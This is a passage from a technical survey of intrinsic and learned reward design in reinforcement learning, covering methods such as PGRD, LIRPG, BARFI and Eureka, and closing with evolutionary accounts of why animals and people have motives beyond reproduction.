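Suppose an episode has four steps, γ is 0.9 and the first three bonuses are 1 each. Their discounted sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The method subtracts 3.72 on the last step, which also discounts to 2.71. The discounted bonuses in every episode therefore sum to zero, so no policy can increase its return by seeking them. The method requires that the bonus at each step not depend on the agent's later actions, so it works for most curiosity bonuses but not for empowerment.

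A curiosity bonus that is later subtracted in full can still change how an agent learns. A new agent learns from the bonus long before it learns to predict the subtraction, so it explores more at first and less later. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay. In effect, the bonus works only while the agent is too limited to predict the subtraction.

The final deduction can become very large, though. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 1 on every step, an episode of 1,000 steps would end with a deduction of about 2.3 million. Forbes and colleagues also warn that the agent may at first learn to regard the end of an episode as bad. One of their remedies is to subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that both the adjusted bonuses and the final deduction average zero. They also describe a more general method that can subtract each bonus earlier, for example a few steps after adding it, though subtracting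 it immediately would cancel it out.

In tests on Cliff Walking and DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, the converted bonuses kept agents from settling on poor policies and sometimes sped up training.

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling everything at the end of an episode, because what an agent has learned is still useful in the next one, so their potentials carry over between episodes. But both groups still preserve the policy that is best for the task's own reward. This makes sense if the agent can eventually learn that policy. It is less helpful for an agent like the one in the Dark Room, which can never represent its world correctly and did better with a permanent penalty for places it modelled badly.

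### Combining intrinsic rewards

Belikov considers agents with no task reward and suggests that different intrinsic rewards could make up for each other's weaknesses. In one of his examples, an agent learns several skills and earns a reward when an observer can tell from its position which skill it is using. The agent could divide a circular field into slices, one per skill, and never go far from the centre. Adding a reward for novelty would push it outwards.

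He doubts that a better reward alone can stop an agent from staying at a toy indefinitely. People enjoy video games too, but they eventually have to eat. He therefore proposes a predator-prey world in which every action uses energy, and low energy makes the agent's movements weaker and less precise. Food restores energy but gives no reward. An agent that seeks empowerment should still look for food, because without energy it loses control over what happens. It would eat to keep its empowerment, without the separate reward for eating that the search in Boxes had to find.

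His second proposal is a network of small agents, each with its own intrinsic reward, to test whether they take on different roles without a shared goal. The third is an agent with two levels. The lower level first practises movement, rewarded for a mixture of learning progress, prediction error and variety. The upper level then sets goals for it.

These plans have no results yet, and they don't settle how much weight each reward should get. Belikov also expects that a fixed combination could run out of new things to reward, and an agent might then repeat the same few behaviours. In the predator-prey world, he plans to compare moving prey with stationary food, because an agent might chase prey for reasons unrelated to energy.

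## Learning a reward by gradient ascent, and whether the search repays its cost

An agent can also learn how much weight each part of its reward should get. The searches in Hungry-Thirsty and the foraging worlds tested one set of weights at a time, running whole simulated lives for each. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which adjusts the weights during a single life. As far as they knew, it was the first algorithm to do this.

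PGRD works because a planning agent turns its reward into behaviour by a fixed procedure. If the weight on novelty rises slightly, the planner scores novel actions slightly higher, the agent chooses them a little more often, and the number of worms it eats changes. The reward weights are therefore also parameters of the agent's policy. Policy-gradient methods already existed for adjusting such parameters to raise average reward. PGRD uses one of them, Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter's OLPOMDP, to adjust the reward weights so that fitness rises.

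### One step of the algorithm

The agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, r(i, o, a) = θ · φ(i, o, a). Here φ is the list of features, θ the list of weights, o the observation and a the action. The internal state i holds whatever the agent records about its past, such as when it last visited each cell. At each time step, the agent does four things:

1. It plans. With a model T of its environment, it scores each action by looking d moves beyond it, where Q₀ = r and
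   Q_d(o, a) = r(i, o, a) + γ Σ_{o′} T(o′|o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b)
2. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities μ(a) = e^{τQ_d(o, a)} / Σ_b e^{τQ_d(o, b)}. This is a soft-max rule, and a larger τ favours the best-scoring action more strongly.
3. It updates a trace z, which records how its recent choices depended on the weights:
   z ← ξz + τ [∇Q_d(o, a) − Σ_b μ(b) ∇Q_d(o, b)]
4. It updates the weights, where f is the fitness it gained on this step:
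   θ ← θ + α (f z − λθ)

The agent then updates its internal state and starts again. The soft-max rule is needed because an agent that always took the top-scoring action would respond to a small change in the weights either abruptly or not at all.

The gradient ∇Q_d(o, a) states how fast the score of an action rises with each weight. Sorg and colleagues compute it with a recursion that they adapt from work by Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári:

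∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇r(i, o, a) + γ Σ_{o′} T(o′|o, a) Σ_b π_{d−1}(b|o′) ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b)

The recursion starts from ∇Q₀ = ∇r, and the policy π_{d−1} picks the best action in the rest of the plan. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, then ∇r = φ. The gradient is then the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows its plan, which the planner can compute while it adds up the rewards.

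Suppose novelty is the only feature, its weight starts at 0, d is 1, γ is 0.9 and τ is 1. If the agent goes left, it expects novelty of 0.5 on this step and the next, for a discounted total of 0.95. If it goes right, it expects 0.9 on both steps, for a total of 1.71. Because the weight is 0, both actions score 0 and the agent picks each with probability 0.5. If it goes right, the trace rises by 0.38, which is 1.71 minus the average of the two totals, 1.33. If it also eats a worm on this step, and α is 0.1 and λ is 0, the weight on novelty rises to 0.038. The next time it faces this choice, it will go right with probability 0.507. If ξ is 0.9 and the agent instead eats the worm three steps later, the choice gets 73% as much credit.

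With λ = 0, the weights don't change until the agent first gains some fitness, so the initial reward has to lead the agent to its first worm. Sorg acknowledges that PGRD has no systematic way of exploring, and asks whether the algorithm that designs the reward might itself benefit from a designed reward.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Sorg and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weights converge to the stable resting points of

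dθ/dt = g(θ) − λθ

where g(θ) approximates the gradient of long-run average fitness, closely if ξ is near 1. Such a point is typically near a local optimum, so a better reward may exist elsewhere.

The proof assumes a fixed model, though not necessarily a correct one, and finite sets of states, observations and actions. λ must be positive, and the learning rates α must have an infinite sum while their squares have a finite sum. For every choice of weights, the agent and its environment must settle into a single long-run pattern wherever they start, which rules out worlds where an early mistake has permanent effects. The weights must also never reach a value at which the policy is not differentiable, as can happen when two plans tie.

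The experiments don't meet all these conditions. They use a constant learning rate and set λ to 0, and in some of them the agent learns its model while it acts. Sorg adds that the recency records violate the assumption of a finite internal state. The theorem is a reason to expect PGRD to behave sensibly, but the evidence that it works in these cases comes from the experiments.

When d is 0, the agent ignores its model and chooses by immediate reward alone. PGRD is then the same as OLPOMDP, and the reward serves only as a list of preferences among actions. If the reward can be any table, planning deeper doesn't reduce the range of possible policies, because a table can be chosen to produce any behaviour.

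### Foraging at different depths

The first tests used the three-corridor foraging world, with the worm always visible and one move in ten failing. The agent started with the fitness-based reward and learned its model by counting. Eating now gave the reward immediately, so an agent with d = 6 could foresee a meal from anywhere.

Sorg and colleagues tried two sets of features. One was a table with a separate weight for each pair of observation and action, 324 in all according to Sorg's thesis. The other had only four weights, for the fitness-based reward, a constant, the time since the agent was last in its current cell, and the time since it last took the same action there. Averages over 130 runs of 5,000 steps showed this pattern:

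| Planning depth d | Table of weights | Four weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches the best possible fitness | Does poorly |
| 1–2 | Approaches the best possible fitness | Improves, but settles below the best |
| 3–5 | Approaches the best possible fitness | Reaches the best, and sooner than the table |
| 6 | No gain from changing the reward | No gain from changing the reward |

At every depth below 6, agents that adapted their reward did significantly better than agents that kept the fitness-based reward. Both groups learned a model, so better models cannot explain the difference.

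The result for four weights at depth 0 is poor because the recency of the current cell is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cannot affect the choice of an agent that considers only immediate reward. Recency matters only once the agent can foresee which cell an action leads to.

Three further experiments gave the agent other weaknesses:

- **A wrong model.** The agent's fixed model left out the walls between corridors. With the table of weights, agents at all depths still reached the best possible fitness, but learning took more than ten times as long. The agent with d = 0, which ignored the model, learned fastest.
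- **A hidden worm.** The agent saw the worm only when it was in the same cell. With the fitness-based reward, planning made agents worse than they were at depth 0. With the four weights, PGRD improved them at every depth, but only slightly at depth 0. The table did not help here, because it contains nothing about the past.
- **Acrobot.** The agent had a perfect model of the two-part arm but could not plan far enough ahead to find the best action. PGRD with d = 6 did better than with d = 0, and both did better than agents with a fixed reward.

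In the wrong-model test, Sorg and colleagues had to start the weights near 0, because starting from the fitness-based reward made the agent explore too poorly to learn. They also chose the best α and ξ for each depth in the foraging tests by trying many combinations, so although PGRD finds its weights in one lifetime, it took many earlier lifetimes to find settings that let it do so.

### Larger planners

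A complete planning tree is impractical when there are many states, so Sorg and colleagues extended PGRD in 2011 to planners that sample possible futures. One of these, UCT, simulates a limited number of futures, favoring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. PGRD estimates each gradient by averaging the features along the simulated futures. This is approximate because changing the reward also changes which futures UCT simulates. Guo and colleagues later adapted PGRD to learn their Atari bonuses.

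Sorg's thesis tests the UCT version on Othello, where fitness is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The learned reward had one weight for each of the board's 64 squares, and UCT applied it to the position after every simulated move. Sorg compared it with end scores built from the same 64 features. The opponent was a UCT player with the same planning horizon and the fitness-based reward.

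When the players looked 2 moves ahead, the learned reward did no better than the end scores. At 16 moves it beat all of them, and at 32 moves it did not differ significantly from the best end scores found. Sorg suspects that 100 simulated futures were too few for plans of 32 moves, so that neither method could correct the errors.

Those comparisons did not count PGRD's computation against the agent. Sorg's thesis leaves this for future work, but notes that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

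### Charging the agent for the search

Bratman and colleagues took up the question of cost in 2012 with the distinction between weak and strong mitigation. In the earlier notation, weak mitigation means

J(r\*) > J(r_F)

This condition ignores the cost of finding the better reward.

For strong mitigation, let A_k be a planner with the fitness-based reward, where k is a setting such as depth that affects how much computation it uses. Let CA_k be the same planner with an added component C that searches for a better reward, and let J now stand for an agent's expected fitness. With a budget B for each decision, strong mitigation means

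max_{k : cost(CA_k) ≤ B} J(CA_k) > max_{k : cost(A_k) ≤ B} J(A_k)

Each side of the comparison may use the best setting the budget allows. The result applies only to a particular planner, search method, environment and budget, so whether a search is worthwhile can change with the budget.

The added component is a critic that, unlike the one in the standard diagram, learns which rewards to give. Bratman and colleagues call the design Nested Optimal Reward and Control. The critic is itself a reinforcement learner, and its own reward is fitness. At each step, it observes the environment and the internal state of the planner, or actor, and its action is to choose a reward function. The actor then plans with that reward function and acts.

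The critic has to decide when to keep a reward that seems good and when to try another. One step is rarely enough to judge a reward, because the previous reward may have left the actor far from food. The AtEase algorithm therefore keeps each reward for a while before judging it. If every reward's average fitness settles within some finite time, AtEase will probably come close to the fitness of the best reward in its set. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the settling time and the other quantities in the theorem.

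AtEase needs a finite list of rewards. PGRD can serve as the critic when the weights vary continuously, and a Q-learning critic can choose a different reward in each state.

### Tests at equal processor time

The smallest test world was a five-by-three grid with food at the end of each corridor. Food worth 0.01 per bite never ran out, while a single piece worth 1 moved to another corridor whenever the agent ate it. A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead to reach the large piece may keep taking small bites. The critic could add rewards for cells the agent had not visited recently, for actions it had rarely tried, and for distance from the large piece. AtEase chose among 125 combinations of weights, while PGRD could use any weights.

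With processor time below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the designer did better with a critic and a shallower planner. Above that, the conventional planner did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally. The other small worlds gave these results:

| World | Planner | Result with the model given | Result with a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging world with pits | UCT | Critic better below about 8 ms | Critic better at every budget tested |
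| Foraging world with dark rooms | UCT | PGRD critic better below about 2 ms | Critic better at every budget tested |
| Taxi | Planner that learns values from simulated trips | Q-learning critic better below about 4 ms | Q-learning critic did not do well |

When the two foraging agents had to learn their models, the critic had an extra advantage because its rewards made the actor explore, which improved the model. A simpler exploration method might provide some of that gain. The conventional agents took random actions one time in ten, but Bratman and colleagues did not compare the critic with a fixed novelty bonus.

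In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger from one of four places and delivers them to another. The critic's list contained 36 rewards, such as one for having the taxi in a particular cell. AtEase did badly because no single reward on the list helps much throughout the trip. A reward for being at the passenger's location helps the agent before the pick-up and hinders it afterwards. The Q-learning critic could switch between rewards, in effect setting one subgoal after another. Bratman and colleagues suggest that this critic failed when the actor used a learned model because the actor kept changing along with its model, which made the effects of each reward hard to learn.

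Another experiment used Othello on six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards, with a PGRD critic that learned weights for the squares. The opponent was a conventional UCT player that simulated 100 futures of 20 moves each. The agents simulated between 50 and 500 futures of 5 to 25 moves, and each agent played 12 trials of 30,000 games. At the largest setting, the critic nearly doubled the time per decision, but agents with a critic still scored higher than conventional agents that used the same time per decision, because they played better with fewer and shorter simulations.

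The comparison is less convincing at the highest budgets. The largest conventional agent used only about half as much time as the largest agent with a critic, and the test included no larger conventional agent that could use the remaining time. The results at lower budgets don't have this problem.

The conventional Othello player learned nothing from its 30,000 games, while the critic adjusted its weights throughout, so the gain may come partly from learning in general rather than from learning a reward. Sorg's comparison with learned end scores is more informative because both methods had the same features and learned from play. The learned reward had a clear advantage at only one of the three horizons he tested. Neither set of tests compared learned rewards with learned end scores at equal processor time.

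### Using one search many times

Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can be useful in practice if the designer uses the reward long enough that the computation spent finding it adds little to each decision. Suppose a critic doubles the time per decision for 30,000 games of Othello, and the designer then fixes the reward and switches the critic off. After 300,000 games in total, the search has added only 10% to the average time per decision. The added time per decision approaches zero as the designer copies the reward into more identical agents.

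The computation needed to plan further ahead does not fall in this way, because the agent has to make a new plan at each decision. A reward that does worse than deeper planning during one life could therefore do better over many lives. Evolution is an extreme case, since each animal inherits the result of a search carried out over its ancestors' lives.

The saving depends on whether the reward is still suitable when the designer reuses it. New agents that plan further ahead may need a different reward, or only the fitness-based one. A fixed reward also can't adjust if the environment changes, unlike a critic that is still running. The agent must still compute its reward at every step, which may require a lot of memory if the reward depends on a long history.

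Like rewards, end scores, value functions and complete policies can be learned once, stored and reused many times. If Sorg is right that rewards transfer well between environments, a stored reward should stay useful for longer than the others. To test this, a designer would have to learn each with the same amount of computation and compare how well they work in new environments.

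## Rewards learned by neural networks and written by language models

PGRD adjusts the rewards of agents that plan, but many agents instead choose actions with a policy network, which takes in the current state and outputs a probability for each action. A new reward affects such an agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it, so to improve the reward, a designer has to work out how it changes what the agent learns. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) introduced a method for this called LIRPG.

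### The two-level gradient

LIRPG adds a second network to the agent, with parameters η, that computes a learned reward r_η(s, a). The policy network, with parameters θ, learns from the task reward plus λ times the learned reward. The reward network's objective is the task reward alone, which serves as fitness.

After each episode, the agent first updates its policy:

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_total(θ)

Here J_total is the expected discounted sum of both rewards. The agent then changes the learned reward in whatever direction would have made the updated policy better at the task:

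η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task(θ′)

The learned reward affects J_task only through the updated policy θ′, so the chain rule splits this gradient into two factors:

∇_η J_task(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J_task(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

The first factor is how much task performance would change if the updated policy changed slightly. The second is how much the updated policy would change if the learned reward changed slightly. For one sampled action a_t, it is

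∇_η θ′ = αλ [Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i)] ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t)

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow it. Raising the learned reward at a later step i therefore makes the action at step t more likely, with the effect discounted for the delay.

Suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. Going right earns a task reward of 1, and going left earns nothing. The probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), and the learned reward for going right is η. Both θ and η start at 0, and α, β and λ are all 1. The policy update gives θ′ = 0.25(1 + η), so θ′ is 0.25 and the second factor is also 0.25. The agent now goes right with probability 0.562, which makes the first factor 0.562 × 0.438, or 0.246. The product of the two factors is about 0.062, so η rises by that amount and the next policy update will be slightly larger. In this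 simple task, the learned reward only speeds up learning. It can do more when the task reward arrives late, because the learned reward can immediately follow a good action.

Zheng and colleagues tested LIRPG on 15 Atari games, training for 50 million steps on each. It scored higher than the same learner (A2C) trained on the task reward alone in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. In 13 games, it also beat an agent given a constant bonus for staying alive. However, they searched over two settings of the learned-reward agent and reported the best results, while A2C kept its default settings, so tuning may account for some of the smaller gains.

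They did no such tuning for each task in their tests on five simulated robots, where they gave the agent the accumulated task reward only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. When they trained the policy on the learned reward alone, three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better, so the reward network had evidently learned a good deal about the task.

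LIRPG evaluates a reward by its effect over only one policy update, so a reward that made the agent worse for ten episodes and much better afterwards would appear bad.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, applied a related method to a five-by-five version of Hungry-Thirsty. They adjusted the rewards for eating and drinking so that these pushed the policy in the same direction as the task reward did. The agent outperformed LIRPG, and the learned rewards for drinking and eating were about equal. The method also penalises weights for moving away from their starting values, so part of the reward for drinking may reflect its starting value. A person still had to choose eating and drinking as the events that could earn a reward.

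### A reward that depends on a whole life

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, returned to the original form of the optimal reward problem, with many lives and a new, untrained agent in each. Their reward network is recurrent, which means that it has a memory it updates at every step. The reward can therefore depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life, including past task rewards and the ends of episodes. The agent learns from this reward alone. The reward network's objective is

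J(η) = 𝔼_{θ₀, T} 𝔼_τ [G_life]

Here θ₀ is the agent's random starting policy, T is a task drawn from a range of tasks, τ is the history of one life, and G_life is the sum of task rewards over that life. Unlike fitness in the 2010 definition, this sum is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value.

An agent's life can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through with the chain rule. Zheng and colleagues differentiate through five, and use a second recurrent network to estimate how much task reward the agent will earn in the rest of its life.

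They tried the method in four grid worlds:

| World | What varies | What the learned reward came to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms: four rooms with an invisible goal | The goal's position, from life to life | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
| Random ABC: one room with objects A, B and C | The objects' values, from life to life | Trying A and C, then keeping to the better one, and always avoiding B |
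| Key-Box: three boxes that open only with a key | The boxes' values, from life to life, and all positions, from episode to episode | Fetching the key, which is worth nothing by itself, before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Keeping to the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

Random ABC illustrates why the reward has to account for later episodes. The agent can reach only one object per episode. A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0 and C from 0 to 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. An agent that always goes to C gets 0.25 per episode on average, or 12.5 over a life of 50 episodes. Trying A for the first time yields 0 on average, 0.25 less than going to C. But the better of A and C is worth about 0.40 on average, so an agent that tries both and keeps to the better one can expect about 19.3 over its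 life.

If the reward network's objective were the return from a single episode, a trip to A would lower the network's score whenever A turned out to be bad. Zheng and colleagues tested this objective too, and the lifetime objective did better in every world except Empty Rooms. They also tested a reward network that took in only the current step, which did much worse because it had no information about which places or objects the agent had already tried.

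The swaps in Non-stationary ABC come at regular times, and the reward network learned to anticipate them. A few episodes before a swap, it began to give negative rewards for the agent's current behavior. The policy became more random, and the agent recovered from the swap sooner than agents with the other rewards.

### Comparison with designed bonuses and stored policies

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with a visit-count bonus and, in Empty Rooms, with a prediction-error bonus too. Both bonuses kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, whereas the learned reward stopped, because every life in its training had exactly one goal. In Random ABC, agents with the learned reward came close to a strategy that the researchers had written by hand. In Key-Box, agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box.

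This comparison favours the learned reward, because agents with the designed bonuses start each life with no information from earlier ones. The reward network for Empty Rooms had learned from about half a billion steps of earlier experience, judging by the training settings. A designer who knew there was only one goal could also have written a bonus that stopped once the agent found it.

A fairer comparison is with RL², which trains a recurrent policy over many lives and then reuses the policy itself. RL² did better than the learned reward. Its agents could already find their way around in their first episode, whereas agents with the learned reward moved randomly at first and caught up later. So if the next agent will be just like the last one, it is probably better to store the policy than the reward.

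The learned reward was more useful when the agent changed. In Random ABC, the researchers reversed the agent's controls in one test, so that left meant right and up meant down, and added four diagonal moves in another. In a third, they gave the reward to Q-learning agents, although it had been developed with a different kind of learner. New agents learned well from it in all three tests. RL² did badly with reversed controls, and its policy could not be used in the other two tests. These results give some support to Sorg's view that rewards transfer better than policies, but they come from a single five-by-five room.

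### Do the learned rewards remove the designer's choices?

In Boxes, Singh and colleagues chose by hand what the reward could depend on. The 2020 reward network had to derive visit counts and which objects were uncertain from the agent's history, and it still learned to reward exploration. This result largely answers the objection that the early searches found curiosity only because researchers had included it among the options.

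However, the researchers designed each world to require a certain kind of exploration, and put little in it that was irrelevant. So we can't tell from the experiments how often a search would find a reward for novelty in worlds not designed for the purpose.

A reward this flexible also brings back the problem of rewards that dictate behaviour. Singh and colleagues expected the reward to capture what all environments share, while the agent's value function learned the particulars of one. In Random ABC, the reward network's memory holds those particulars. It records what A and C yielded and rewards the agent for going to the better one, so the agent only has to learn to follow the reward. The learned reward is good evidence about which exploration strategy works best, but it resembles an animal's lasting taste for novelty less than the simple inverse-recency bonus does.

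In 2016, Guo and colleagues trained a network to compute reward bonuses for Atari games directly from screen images, which answers the objection about features in a richer setting. In Q\*Bert, for example, the character can step off a pyramid and fall for many frames before it loses a life. The score doesn't change during the fall, but the learned bonus penalised the step over the edge, which made up for the planner's short horizon.

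The learned bonus also increased the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues compared it with two planners that had no bonus but slightly more than 300 milliseconds per decision. One looked twice as far ahead, and the other simulated twice as many futures. The planner with the learned bonus beat the better of these two in 15 of the 25 games. This would count as strong mitigation by Bratman and colleagues' standard if the training were ignored, but the bonus took up to 5,000 games to learn.

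### Correcting a bad bonus

Designers often have a rough idea of what should help an agent, and the idea may be wrong. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use a two-level method to decide how far to trust it. They combine the task reward r_p with the designer's bonus r_aux:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r_p(s, a) + φ₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

The method, BARFI, adjusts the three weights φ so that the agent's final policy does well on the task reward. If Δ(θ, φ) is the policy's update, then Δ = 0 once learning has settled. Differentiating this condition gives

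dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂φ

The designer can therefore calculate how changing the weights would affect the final policy without tracing every update that led to it. But this objective leaves out any fitness the agent loses while it learns, which the lifetime objective includes.

In one grid world, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a misguided bonus of 50 for each visit to the centre. It could collect a high total by circling the centre and never reaching the goal. BARFI learned to penalise the centre instead. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, Gupta and colleagues tried a bonus for imitating a bad policy. Adding this bonus to the task reward gave a score of 9, while BARFI scored 476. When the bonus was for imitating a good policy, BARFI scored only slightly lower than the simple sum, 487 against 499. But BARFI relies on the task reward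 to detect a bad bonus, and it cannot correct a task reward that is itself wrong.

### Language models that write reward code

A neural network's reward is hard for a person to read or edit. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write the reward as a short computer program. They took their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues, with programs as the set of candidate rewards. For each task, the search repeats three steps:

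1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. A new agent trains on each reward, and the task's fitness function scores the resulting policy.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of this and repeated the search five times, which makes 400 candidate rewards per task. They used 29 tasks with simulated robots, including many for a pair of robotic hands. The best programs matched or beat rewards written by experts on 24 tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the experts. A single fitness score shows that a reward has failed but gives little indication of which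 part to change. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without the record for each part, the average score on the nine tasks outside the two-handed set fell by 28.6%.

Later methods are mainly meant to make this search less wasteful. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes several from 2025. R\* produces a quarter of its candidates by moving part of one reward into another, without calling the language model, and it fits the numbers in each reward separately. ROSKA avoids training every policy from scratch. In LaRes, all agents learn from the same stored experience, with the rewards recalculated for each agent.

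*RF-Agent* (2026) treats successive drafts as branches of a tree and searches it much as a game program searches moves. *R²E* (2026) gives different roles to different calls to the language model, on the grounds that earlier methods sample from it without dividing the work. It is hard to say which of these methods is strongest, partly because newer language models could explain some of the gains over Eureka's published results. *RF-Agent* controls for this by rerunning Eureka with the same newer models it uses.

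All of these methods still train agents inside the loop. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that in methods like Eureka, thousands of learning updates follow each call to the language model. In its alternative, the language model rewrites the robot's control program after a single trial. This takes much less computation, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

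There is little evidence so far that language models write rewards for exploration. Ma and colleagues illustrate Eureka with a reward function for turning an object in a robotic hand. The function rewards the right orientation and fingertips close to the object, and later drafts add a penalty for spinning too fast. These terms measure progress on the task, and none rewards novelty.

The form of the programs may be one reason. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robots that navigate, requires every program to compute its reward from the current state. The reward therefore cannot depend on whether the robot has been somewhere before unless the state includes a record of past visits. The 2020 reward network had the same limitation when its input was only the current step. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a 2026 method in which the language model writes both the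 reward and the program that determines what the agent observes. In principle, the observation program could add a record of visits.

### Learning the whole update rule

A learned reward changes what an agent tries to maximise but leaves its learning algorithm alone. In the policy-gradient update

θ ← θ + α G ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

it changes only the return G. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for an article in *Nature*, describe a search for the whole rule on the right-hand side. In terms of the optimal reward formula, they keep the task's own reward r and search over the agent A.

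The search also covers what the agent should predict. Watkins designed Q-learning to predict returns, but a discovered rule can have the agent predict something else. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an earlier paper on this approach, aimed to learn both what to predict and how to use the predictions. Oh and colleagues report that the predictions in their newer rule indicate when large rewards are about to arrive and how random the policy is about to become.

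The rule came from the combined experience of many agents in many environments. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari and worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, benchmarks outside its training set. A version trained on a wider range of environments did better still.

A designer can give a learned reward to a different learner, as Zheng and colleagues did with Q-learning. A learned rule is itself the learner, and the designer can give it a different reward, including a learned one. The argument about unbounded agents suggests that a better rule would leave less for a reward other than fitness to correct. But an agent with a learned rule still has limited memory and a limited lifetime, so such a reward might still help it.

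## Derived rewards as an explanation of human and animal motives

If a limited agent does best with a reward other than fitness, evolution may have built such rewards into people for the same reason. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) made this argument in *Information, evolution and utility*, before computer scientists defined the optimal reward problem. They argue that people don't know enough about the world to act well if all they want is descendants.

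### Why eating has to be pleasant

In their model, an animal makes a single decision, such as whether to eat some food. If it eats, it succeeds with probability p, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If it refuses, it succeeds with probability q. The animal estimates each probability from an imperfect signal. Success is worth 1 to the animal and failure 0, and eating itself gives it an extra reward u.

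Let Δ = p − q be the true benefit of eating and δ the animal's estimate of it. The animal eats if u + δ > 0. The best value of u follows in three steps:

1. A small change in u affects the animal's choice only when it is almost indifferent, which means that δ is close to −u.
2. If eating is beneficial on average in those cases, a slightly larger u would raise fitness. If eating is harmful on average, a slightly smaller u would.
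3. At the best u, neither change helps, so 𝔼[Δ | δ = −u] = 0.

If the animal's estimates are correct, Δ averages zero whenever δ is zero, and the best u is 0. This animal needs only the wish to reproduce, and any pleasure in eating would sometimes make it eat when it shouldn't. Similarly, the unbounded agents of Sorg and colleagues gain nothing from a different reward.

Now suppose that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the animal knows it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. This estimate is too high on average, so the animal refuses food too often. It succeeds 50% of the time with u = 0 and 52.5% of the time with the best reward, u = 1/3. An animal that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the pleasure of eating closes a little under half of the gap.

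Evolution could have improved the estimates instead. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the animal uses one rule to interpret every signal, although signals differ in reliability. They think this is a fair simplification because tastes evolve more easily than knowledge. Small mutations can strengthen a taste for carrots, whereas inborn knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would require a vast number of coordinated changes. An animal also cannot learn from its own few births which nutrients lead to healthy offspring.

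### Temptation and fear

On this account, the pleasure of an act makes up for the part of its value that the animal overlooks, rather than reflecting its whole value. The pleasure matters only in close decisions, where it can change what the animal does. Courtship may be as necessary as sex, but an animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship.

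If 𝔼[Δ | δ] = a + bδ, with a and b positive, the best reward is a/b. A small b means the animal's estimate δ is a poor predictor of Δ, and the best reward is then large enough to outweigh the estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can stop themselves from blinking for only a few seconds, and they rarely have good evidence that they should.

The same reasoning may explain temptation. A hunter often has good evidence that a particular trip is dangerous. Someone with a steak in front of him has worse evidence that he can do without it, because famine can follow many years of plenty. A person with a very strong taste for steak would hunt recklessly, and one with a weak taste would leave food uneaten. A moderate taste for steak, together with discomfort at leaving a visible steak, avoids both mistakes. In one numerical example, the best reward for taking an option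 is 1/8, with an additional penalty of 1/4 for refusing it when it is in plain sight.

They also ask why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. Eating a poisonous mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise causes illness. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. Someone who wrongly believes the mushroom is safe will almost certainly survive the first meal, fall ill and never eat the mushroom again. Fear is therefore more useful for dangers that give no warning, even if a single exposure is less deadly.

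### Happiness as a measuring instrument

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, start from limits on happiness itself. They want to explain why people get used to what they have and compare themselves with others. A 2005 draft of the article makes three main assumptions:

- Happiness has a lowest and a highest level, which we can call 0 and 1.
- A person cannot distinguish two plans if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small amount ε, and chooses at random among the plans that seem as good as the best.
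- Selection favours the happiness function that leads to the highest average output, such as the amount of fruit gathered. Output depends on both the plan and luck.

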